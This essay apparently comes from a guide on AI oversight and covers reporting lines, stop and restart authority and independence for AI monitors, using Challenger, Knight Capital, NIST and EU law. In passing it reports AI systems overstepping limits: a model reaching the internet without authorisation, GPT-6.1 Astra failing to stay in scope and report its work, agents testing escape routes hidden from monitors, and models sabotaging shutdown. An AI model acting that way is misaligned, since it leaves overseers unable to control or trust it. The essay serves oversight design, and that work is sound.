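With dual reporting, the monitor sends the same report to two recipients who do not answer to each other, or at least to one outside the operating team. Suppose operators act on 70 per cent of serious reports and senior managers on 60 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

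1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.88

However, each group may assume the other is dealing with the report. If the shares then drop to 40 and 30 per cent, the combined share is 1 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.58, which is worse than reporting to the operators alone. One named person should therefore have to reply, and the other recipient should check that the reply arrives and makes sense.

Dual reporting has other drawbacks. Operators may tell the monitor less if anything they say could reach their manager. Managers who receive every report may stop reading them, so the monitor might send them severe cases at once and the rest in a weekly summary.

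### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how a warning about the O-rings was passed through the organisation the night before the launch.

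Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard in the afternoon that the night would be very cold. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F, and on that flight more hot gas had leaked past the first seal than on any other. At 5:45 p.m. they raised their concern in a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought the engineers were recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, but Reinartz did not. The sample report puts the recommendation in a separate row to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

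In a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, and the launch went ahead.

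Lund later told the commission that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern because he did not have the data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

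A monitor does not need such proof to justify a delay. If p is the probability of harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of waiting, waiting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose keeping the refund agent offline overnight costs the shop $300, and a leak of customer data would cost $100,000. The monitor should keep the agent offline if the chance of a leak is above 0.3 per cent. A manager who wants to be 95 per cent sure of a leak before acting sets a threshold more than 300 times as high.

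Mulloy had a serious objection. He thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that a permanent limit of 53°F might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Such a rule needed far more evidence than a short delay would, but in the first call Thiokol had suggested only a short delay, until noon or the afternoon.

The warning went no further up the reporting line. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a matter for his own level and believed it was resolved. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas did not pass this on either, because he was not in the launch decision chain.

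When a member of the commission asked Mulloy why he had not escalated the decision, he said he had, to Reinartz and Lucas. Marshall's managers in effect had two reporting lines, one to the centre's director and one to the shuttle programme, and the warning went up only the first, in a milder form. Dual reporting cannot work if the manager who reports to both lines chooses what each one hears.

Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the shuttle would have launched that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Officials are not the most reliable witnesses when they say after a disaster that they would have stopped it, but these officials had no chance to act on the objections.

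### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster for years, used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from people who need it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history from 2006, describes it as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. Barkett and colleagues define it more generally as a natural result of dividing up work and reporting through a hierarchy, which means it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

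Aldrich's testimony gives several examples of information that never reached him. NASA's projects had to log every anomaly from a flight and send the log to his office, but the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. Marshall was buying new rocket casings to test better joints, but the money came directly from headquarters and he never saw the request. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the constraint existed.

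Vaughan first suspected misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind in the archives, where she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures and that the commission had misunderstood the managers' technical language. The commission judged the managers more harshly, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. The remedy depends on which account is right. NASA could replace reckless managers, but if the managers sincerely believed that they had dealt with the matter, their successors would probably act the same way.

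A second accident supports Vaughan's reading. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recounts that engineers had asked for satellite images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers refused, having concluded without adequate data that the damage could wait until after landing. The engineers lost the argument because they lacked evidence that the managers had kept them from getting. By then NASA had different managers, and Vaughan found no sign that schedule pressure directly affected their decision. She helped write the official report, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

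Harold Gehman, who led the investigation into the Columbia disaster, told Congress that NASA's safety organisation was "on paper, perfect", but the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he thought it had too few staff to have much influence. An AI company could make the same mistake by sending all reports to a safety committee with no staff to read them.

Barkett and colleagues argue that leading AI companies already suffer from structural secrecy, because safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. They point to safety researchers who resigned and publicly complained that products came first. These resignations show serious disagreement, but they are weak evidence of secrecy, since an executive may hear a warning clearly and reject it. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' warnings and disagreed, while Aldrich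 never heard them. A better reporting line would have helped directly only with Aldrich.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its automated trading system cost it over $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

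In the days before, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. Nobody noticed that the technician had missed the eighth, which still held code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, because the old code no longer registered when an order was complete.

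Knight had a warning an hour and a half earlier. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses.

Unlike the sample report, the emails contained an observation but did not explain the possible harm, recommend anything or require a particular person to answer. Someone who knew Knight's history might have wondered why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors, but anyone else could easily have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

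After 9:30, signs of the problem did reach senior staff. They saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the screen did not show the limit, and they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident. Its technologists tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

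The trading lasted about 45 minutes, so the eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. If Knight could have borne a loss of $20 million, the formula for deadlines gives two minutes. No chain of managers can reliably answer that fast, so Knight needed people, or an automatic control, with permission to disconnect the system before anyone had diagnosed the fault. But in the 89 minutes before trading opened, an ordinary reporting line would have had enough time, with one person responsible for reading the messages and someone for them to phone.

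### Remedies proposed for AI developers

Barkett and colleagues propose that AI companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing, and escalate it outside the chain of managers under pressure to release a product. In the Challenger case, this would have given Aldrich both Thiokol's original recommendation and Mulloy's written reply. NASA did ask for a written document that night, but it asked for Thiokol's reasons for launching.

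A written reply can still be a formality, such as "We have considered this and are comfortable with the risk." The shop could require operators to address the report's recommendation in each reply and to name the evidence that would change their minds.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes more detailed proposals for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Technical teams would report on a regular schedule, after each set increase in the computing power used for a model, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Their reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate team that monitors risk. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for pausing work, so that leaders would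 hear about a danger while they still had time to think.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system, dating from 1959, for sending urgent intelligence. Any official could write a message, and the system delivered it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A president who receives a warning quickly may still do nothing about it, but simultaneous delivery would have removed Reinartz's power to decide whether Aldrich heard about the O-rings.

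The project would also have a channel for dissent, and would have to resolve each concern as well as record it. A representative could raise objections on people's behalf to keep them anonymous. This would protect people less in a small team. If only three engineers had access to a transcript, their manager could probably guess which of them had complained.

### Reporting duties and whistleblower law

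A company's internal rules can't compel it to tell outsiders about a hazard. In the United States, a 2023 federal order required developers to notify the government before training models above a certain size and to share the results of tests for serious risks. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order did not require them to run particular tests or to report that a model had gained a particular ability. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

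Financial law goes further for automated trading. The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to keep written controls and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. This duty achieves little if the reviews miss important risks, as they did at Knight. Its chief executive signed a certificate five months before the losses, relying on a report that eight senior employees had signed. The certificate's wording was defective, but the larger fault was that the reviews behind it had never considered whether the order system might malfunction.

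Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger when the normal reporting line has failed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes extending the federal Whistleblower Protection Act to the project's dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse would also widen a 2013 law that protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger" so that it covers anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

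The narrower wording could leave an AI researcher in much the same position as Boisjoly. The researcher might have three transcripts in which a model hid a mistake, and suspect that the model does this routinely. That may be good reason to investigate before release, but the researcher cannot yet say what harm will follow, or when. Under the wider standard, the researcher would need a reasonable belief that the warning could help, and could leave the proof to an investigation.

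## The authority to stop and to restart

A monitor with stop authority can halt a dangerous system before anyone has discussed the warning, but only if the monitor has the means to do so. The kitchen shop could write a policy that lets the monitor stop the refund agent at any time, then find that only the operators have the password needed to stop it.

In that case the monitor has the right to stop the agent but not the technical means. The shop also needs a trigger, which is the condition under which the monitor must stop the agent, and a restart rule, which specifies who may switch the agent back on and what they must check first. Knight Capital's staff had no agreed trigger for disconnecting their trading system, so it kept running while they looked for the fault.

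Organisations that buy AI often lack the means to stop it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Monique Bhargava explains that customers can't simply shut down a system that runs on someone else's computers. Some companies therefore ask suppliers for contracts that include a way to stop the AI. The kitchen shop controls its own payment account, so it can withdraw the agent's access to that account even if it can't switch off the model.

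### Stops of different sizes

Stopping an AI system can mean anything from holding one payment to ending a training run that has lasted for weeks.

| Stop | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Hold a single refund | All the agent's other work |
| Remove a permission | Cut off the agent's network access | Work that does not need the network |
| Pause an agent | Suspend the refund agent and give its emails to staff | Other agents, including those that use the same model |
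| Withdraw a model | Move every agent to an earlier version | Whatever the earlier version can do |
| Halt training | End or suspend a developer's training run | Models already in use |

Only the developer can halt training. A halt may be necessary long before any customer uses the model, because some training lets a model run code and use other tools, and it can do damage with them.

A small stop interrupts less work, but it depends more on a correct diagnosis. Holding one refund is enough if the refund agent has misread one customer's order, but if the agent misreads every order from a new marketplace, the monitor will have to keep holding refunds.

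According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), automated classifiers check the reasoning and actions of its model Astra and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. When other companies' software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

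Asking the user is a quick way to clear a false alarm. But the user, like the operators of the refund agent, wants the task finished and may approve the action without reading it closely. A safety monitor would have less reason to approve it carelessly.

### The stopping rule

The rule given with the Challenger launch, p > C / H, assumes that waiting would prevent all of the harm. Many stops come too late to do that, or miss the cause. Let p be the probability of harm if the system continues, L the loss if the harm occurs, e the share of that loss that a stop would avert on average, and C the cost of the stop. Stopping is worthwhile when

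p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a stop costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $5 million. The stop is justified if the probability of harm is above 1 per cent. If it works only half the time, the threshold is 2 per cent.

The answer also depends on which smaller stops are available. In the earlier example, keeping the refund agent offline overnight cost $300 and a leak of customer data would cost $100,000. Suppose the monitor suspects a leak through one outside address. Blocking that address costs $5 and would avert 30 per cent of the loss. Cutting off all network access costs $100 and would avert 80 per cent. Pausing the agent costs $300 and would avert 95 per cent. The monitor should move to a larger stop only if the extra protection is worth the extra cost:

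| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss averted if the leak is real | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the address | $5 | $30,000 | 0.02% |
| Cut off all network access as well | $95 | $50,000 | 0.19% |
| Pause the agent | $200 | $15,000 | 1.3% |

If pausing were the only option, it would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.32 per cent. Because cutting off the network gives most of the protection for a third of the cost, the monitor should pause the agent only above 1.3 per cent. Smaller stops also let the monitor act earlier. At 0.1 per cent, blocking the address is worthwhile but pausing the agent is not, so a monitor with only the power to pause should do nothing.

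Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but a rough guess is often enough. If the threshold is 0.3 per cent and the monitor estimates the chance of a leak at between 2 and 20 per cent, the decision is the same anywhere in that range. The rule is less suitable for losses an organisation could not survive. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt a small shop, the shop should stop its system at a lower probability than the formula gives.

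### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI system can harm people who depend on it. For example, an emergency department might use AI to rank arriving patients by urgency. After an update, the monitor might suspect that the system underrates chest pain in women. If the monitor is right, the hospital should expect two serious injuries overnight.

Without the system, nurses would have to rank the patients themselves. If they have not practised this for a year, the delays might cause an average of 0.2 serious injuries a night. The hospital should then switch the system off only if the probability of a fault is above 0.2 / 2, or 10 per cent. If the nurses practise every month and the hospital can call in extra staff, the figure might fall to 0.02 injuries and the threshold to 1 per cent. A good backup therefore lets the monitor act on much weaker evidence. The hospital could also stop the system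 only in part, for example by having a nurse assess every patient with chest pain while the system ranks the others.

A sudden halt can itself do damage. If a monitor cuts off an agent that is moving customer records between databases, some records may end up in neither. Task designers should include points where the agent can stop safely, and the monitor should have information on how long the agent takes to reach the next one.

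Financial firms have a similar problem, because an algorithm that stops abruptly may leave the firm with investments it did not mean to keep. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, to have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and to test these arrangements every year. A similar test of an AI monitor would show whether the stop works and measure the disruption it causes, which would otherwise be a guess.

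### Stopping in time

A justified stop can still come too late. To prevent a harm completely, it has to satisfy a second condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's own monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

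Even if everyone meets these targets, an activity could continue for an hour before anyone decides to pause it. That may be fast enough to interrupt a data theft that takes all day, but it is too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds. The company would need to block such an action before the agent takes it.

Stopping a system can take hours. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI gained unauthorized internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within OpenAI's target for detection, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The public figures do not separate the time spent deciding to stop the run from the time spent halting it.

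When harm builds up gradually, a late stop still averts part of it. If the loss accumulates evenly over a time T and the stop takes effect after a time t, the share averted is

e = 1 − t / T

Suppose the $50,000 stop from the earlier example could interrupt a $5 million loss that accumulates steadily over four hours. A stop after one hour averts 75 per cent of the loss and is justified if the loss is more than 1.3 per cent likely. A stop after two and three-quarter hours, roughly the time OpenAI took in September, averts about 31 per cent, which raises the threshold to 3.2 per cent. A monitor who spends those hours looking for better evidence may find it, but the stop will then prevent less of the loss. It will often be cheaper to stop early and investigate while the system is off.

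### Triggers set in advance

Organisations can write down in advance what will trigger a stop, so that a monitor does not have to argue with the operators during an incident about how much evidence is enough.

A large clinical trial of a new drug often has a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial. They examine the results at planned intervals and can compare the treatment groups, which the trial's own researchers usually cannot do. Before the trial begins, its planners set out how large a difference between the groups should lead the committee to recommend stopping. They often require less evidence to stop a trial because of harm than to stop it because the drug works. The committee normally only advises the trial's sponsor, which makes the final decision.

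A monitor's thresholds have to allow for repeated checks. If a statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference when there is none, and a clinical trial's monitoring committee applies it five times as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Many trials therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks. The kitchen shop's monitor would face the same problem if it tested every day whether the agent's error rate had risen. It would eventually stop the agent even though its error rate had not risen. The monitor could use a stricter daily threshold, or respond to the first warning by checking a larger batch of refunds.

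Algorithmic trading is closer to AI monitoring because the software acts faster than people can. The European regulation sets some triggers that need no human judgement. A trading system must count how often it has applied a strategy and shut itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member re-enables it. Such a limit might have stopped the repeated orders at Knight early.

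Firms also need people to watch for problems that fixed limits don't cover. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the risk management function or an independent risk control function. The independent function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the people monitoring must take remedial action when necessary.

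In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability the European Commission calls "kill functionality". Its compliance staff must always have direct access to this function or be in contact with somebody who has it. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could not cancel only the dangerous ones. An organisation whose AI agents all share one account would have the same problem.

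These rules come close to giving an independent monitor full authority to stop a system, but they do not clearly let the risk function cancel orders over the trader's objection, and each firm writes its own policy on using the kill functionality. The rules are stricter about overrides. A firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it.

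OpenAI's 30-minute rule adds a different protection by requiring the people who want to continue to show that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced before the Challenger launch. However, the research team is among those who decide, and OpenAI did not say what happens if the research and safety teams disagree.

### Why people do not use their authority

Policies that let every worker stop an unsafe job are common in dangerous industries, and some employers have workers sign a pledge to use them. Many workers still carry on with unsafe jobs. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reviews earlier focus groups in which workers described what influenced whether they stopped. Some feared how others would respond or worried about their jobs. Others disagreed about the risk or thought nobody would believe them.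 A formal policy did help, because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping.

Training people to be assertive has had mixed results. Airlines have taught crews to challenge their captains, and some courses made people more willing to do so in training exercises. But Havinga and colleagues report that research has not shown that these programmes as a whole improve safety. They also note that companies can use stop-work policies against workers. Once a company has told everyone to stop unsafe work, it can blame the workers who were present when an accident happens.

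A simple calculation shows how blame can distort a monitor's decision. Let B be the blame a monitor expects for a stop that proves unnecessary, and M the blame for a harm that the monitor could have stopped. A monitor who wants to minimise blame will stop only when

p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + M)

If a missed harm and a false alarm bring the same blame, the monitor waits until the probability of harm is above 50 per cent before stopping the system. For the $50,000 stop that averts $5 million in harm, the organisation would want the monitor to act above 1 per cent. The two thresholds match only if a missed harm brings 99 times as much blame as a false alarm. Punishing misses that severely would give monitors a reason to hide them, so the organisation would do better to attach almost no blame to false alarms.

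Havinga and colleagues also looked at what workers do in practice. Over three months, a researcher observed staff at a water company, mainly crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes. He went out with six repair crews and found that they stopped jobs often, usually by handing them to another crew. The crews found the decision easy when they could see it as finding the best way to get the job done, and they did not think of it as a safety decision.

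Crews seldom stopped work because of written procedures. If a crew could not comply with a procedure, it expected the next crew to have the same difficulty, so stopping seemed pointless. The researchers conclude that companies could encourage stops by giving crews other ways to complete a job that they can arrange themselves.

The study covers one company and defines a stop broadly, as any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished at the assigned time or not doing with the usual crew. Many of these decisions were probably easier than confronting a manager about a serious danger. The crews were also stopping their own work, whereas a safety monitor stops someone else's. Still, the finding fits the hospital example. A monitor who can hand the refund agent's emails to three trained staff will find it easier to pause the agent than one who has to leave 300 customers waiting.

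### Who may restart

NIST's *Stop Work* (2024) sets out how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency with its own laboratories, handles work that presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The process for restarting the work depends on who stopped it.

When employees stop their own work, they tell the manager responsible for it, who evaluates the danger. If the manager agrees, the laboratory must carry out or revise a hazard review, approve it and authorise the work again. If the manager finds no imminent danger, he or she must explain why and direct the staff to restart. An employee who still disagrees must immediately ask the chief safety officer for an inspection, but the procedure does not explicitly require the work to stay stopped in the meantime.

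The manager has less power when the agency's safety office stops the work. A safety officer first gives an oral order, which takes effect at once. The chief safety officer then either lifts it or replaces it with a written order. The written order must state the activity it covers, how to protect people in the meantime, and what has to happen before the officer will consider lifting it. The officer lifts the order only when the danger is gone and unlikely to return.

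This second route suits a safety monitor better, because the people who want to continue can't end the stop alone. Speed matters in a stop, so one person can order it orally. A restart is usually less urgent, and a written order gives everyone the same conditions to meet.

Suppose the kitchen shop's monitor stops the agent after a series of wrong refunds on marketplace orders. The stop could cover only marketplace refunds, which staff would then pay by hand. Before a restart, the operators would have to explain the fault and run the agent on 300 past marketplace orders that they did not use when fixing it. If the agent makes no mistakes, the monitor can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate on such orders is below 1 per cent. The shop could then let it handle only 20 marketplace refunds a day at first, to limit the damage from any undetected fault. The European trading regulation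 similarly requires firms to set limits on the number and value of an algorithm's orders before they deploy it.

NIST also tells staff to use signs, tape or cones so that nobody restarts the work by accident. An AI system needs an equivalent, because many organisations have software that automatically restarts a program when it fails. If the monitor only shuts down the refund agent, this software might restart the agent a minute later. Removing the agent's permission to make payments would be safer, provided that only the monitor can restore that permission.

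### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. The table gives the reasons and restart conditions that it made public.

| What stopped | Stated reason | Who decided | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a model for long tasks, disclosed in July | New kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI; no individual named | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
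| Use of advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face attack in July | The attack | OpenAI; no individual named | One type of work at a time, after checks |
| Training of the latest models intended for release, for two weeks, disclosed in August | The attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | OpenAI; chief executive Sam Altman explained it | After stronger isolation and monitoring; the largest run waited until 28 August |
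| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, in September | The research model's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI; no individual named | 1 October, after security tests and repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Problems with staying in scope and reporting its work | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained it | None; OpenAI shelved the release |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In each case the company that owned the model decided to stop, and its announcements mostly use "we". A safety team may have ordered some of these stops and executives others. The announcements are good evidence that an AI company can halt expensive work, but they do not show that a monitor inside OpenAI could have halted it against the executives' wishes.

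The August case shows the value of a trigger set in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted before it had proof, and by 1 September further tests had convinced it that Astra met the threshold.

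Altman gave a similar reason for acting. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. This trigger is much vaguer than the framework's because it depends on how the company's leaders feel about their own progress.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether the pauses were worthwhile. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the new safeguards came at "great cost". Outside experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that figure excludes the delay to training. OpenAI also estimates that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

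The restarts are harder to assess than the stops. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Twenty-three days later, the research model reached the internet. OpenAI has not said that this was the same run, but the new requirements had evidently not made all its training safe.

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a sensible test to require before a restart, but "trivially" means that harder routes could exist. OpenAI also ran the test and judged the result itself, although it wanted to resume training.

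According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Under the NRC's rule, by contrast, a hospital's radiation safety officer has explicit power to verify corrections.

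OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of stop because the model had not yet reached customers. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The model had improved by giving up less often on difficult tasks, but a more persistent agent may also be more likely to continue without permission, so OpenAI could not release it on the basis of that improvement alone.

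### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities surpassed its ability to keep them safe, but it narrowed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One argument for the change follows from the stopping rule. If a competitor would soon build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic might avert little of the expected loss, so e would be small. But a pause can prevent accidents in Anthropic's own training whatever its competitors do. The new condition is also harder to apply. A monitor can check whether a safeguard has failed, but cannot tell from a transcript how far ahead of its competitors the company is. The company's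 leaders have to judge that, and they have a strong interest in continuing.

In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic held, according to Axios, that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic made this decision itself, so a company may stop particular activities even when it has no general duty to pause.

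### Stop duties in law

Under Article 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, an organisation must suspend its use of a high-risk AI system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the supplier and the authorities. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or emergency patients. The same article requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them in a safe state.

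These articles cover the right, the means and a trigger, but Article 26 does not require the overseer to be independent of the operators. The duties are also not yet in force, because a law that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

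In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order AI systems stopped. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

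These companies would have to keep the technical means to suspend individual accounts, cut off users, stop the model from running, or shut it down completely. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in proportion to the danger. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not get a switch of its own, so the company would have to carry out the order.

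The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also have officials consider smaller measures for the companies' systems, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. They would have to account for the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This would help in a case like the emergency department's, where the harm from a stop depends on whether there is a working alternative.

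One trigger for an emergency order is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, by which time an order could only prevent further harm. Other triggers, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor, could occur before anyone is hurt. But the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials. This process is probably too slow to prevent harm that takes only minutes, so the company would still need its own monitor for such cases.

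A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, so the company could not delay a stop by disputing it. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail, and the company could also go to court. The bill is much less clear about restarting. The government would have to verify that the company had obeyed the order, but the bill sets no conditions for lifting it.

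A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI, it takes in more than $20 million a day, so the fine might cost it less than a complete shutdown. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably be the more serious threat to a large company.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The exclusion is reasonable for tests that provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment, which should not trigger an emergency order. But once the behaviour affects another company's computers, that company needs someone to stop it, even if it began as a test.

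## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A monitor that can stop an AI system may still hesitate to do so. If the kitchen shop's head of sales decides each year whether to renew the monitor's contract, the monitor has a reason to let the refund agent run through the busiest weekend before Christmas, even if the head of sales never makes a threat.

NASA faces the same problem with software whose failure could kill astronauts. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a separate team with its own managers and budget checks this software. NASA requires the team to be technically, managerially and financially independent.

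Technical independence means that the monitor forms its own view of the system from its own evidence. If the shop's operators build the only dashboard the monitor can see, the monitor will miss whatever the dashboard leaves out. Managerial independence means that nobody who wants the work to continue can decide what the monitor examines or overrule its findings. Financial independence means that those people cannot cut the monitor's pay or budget.

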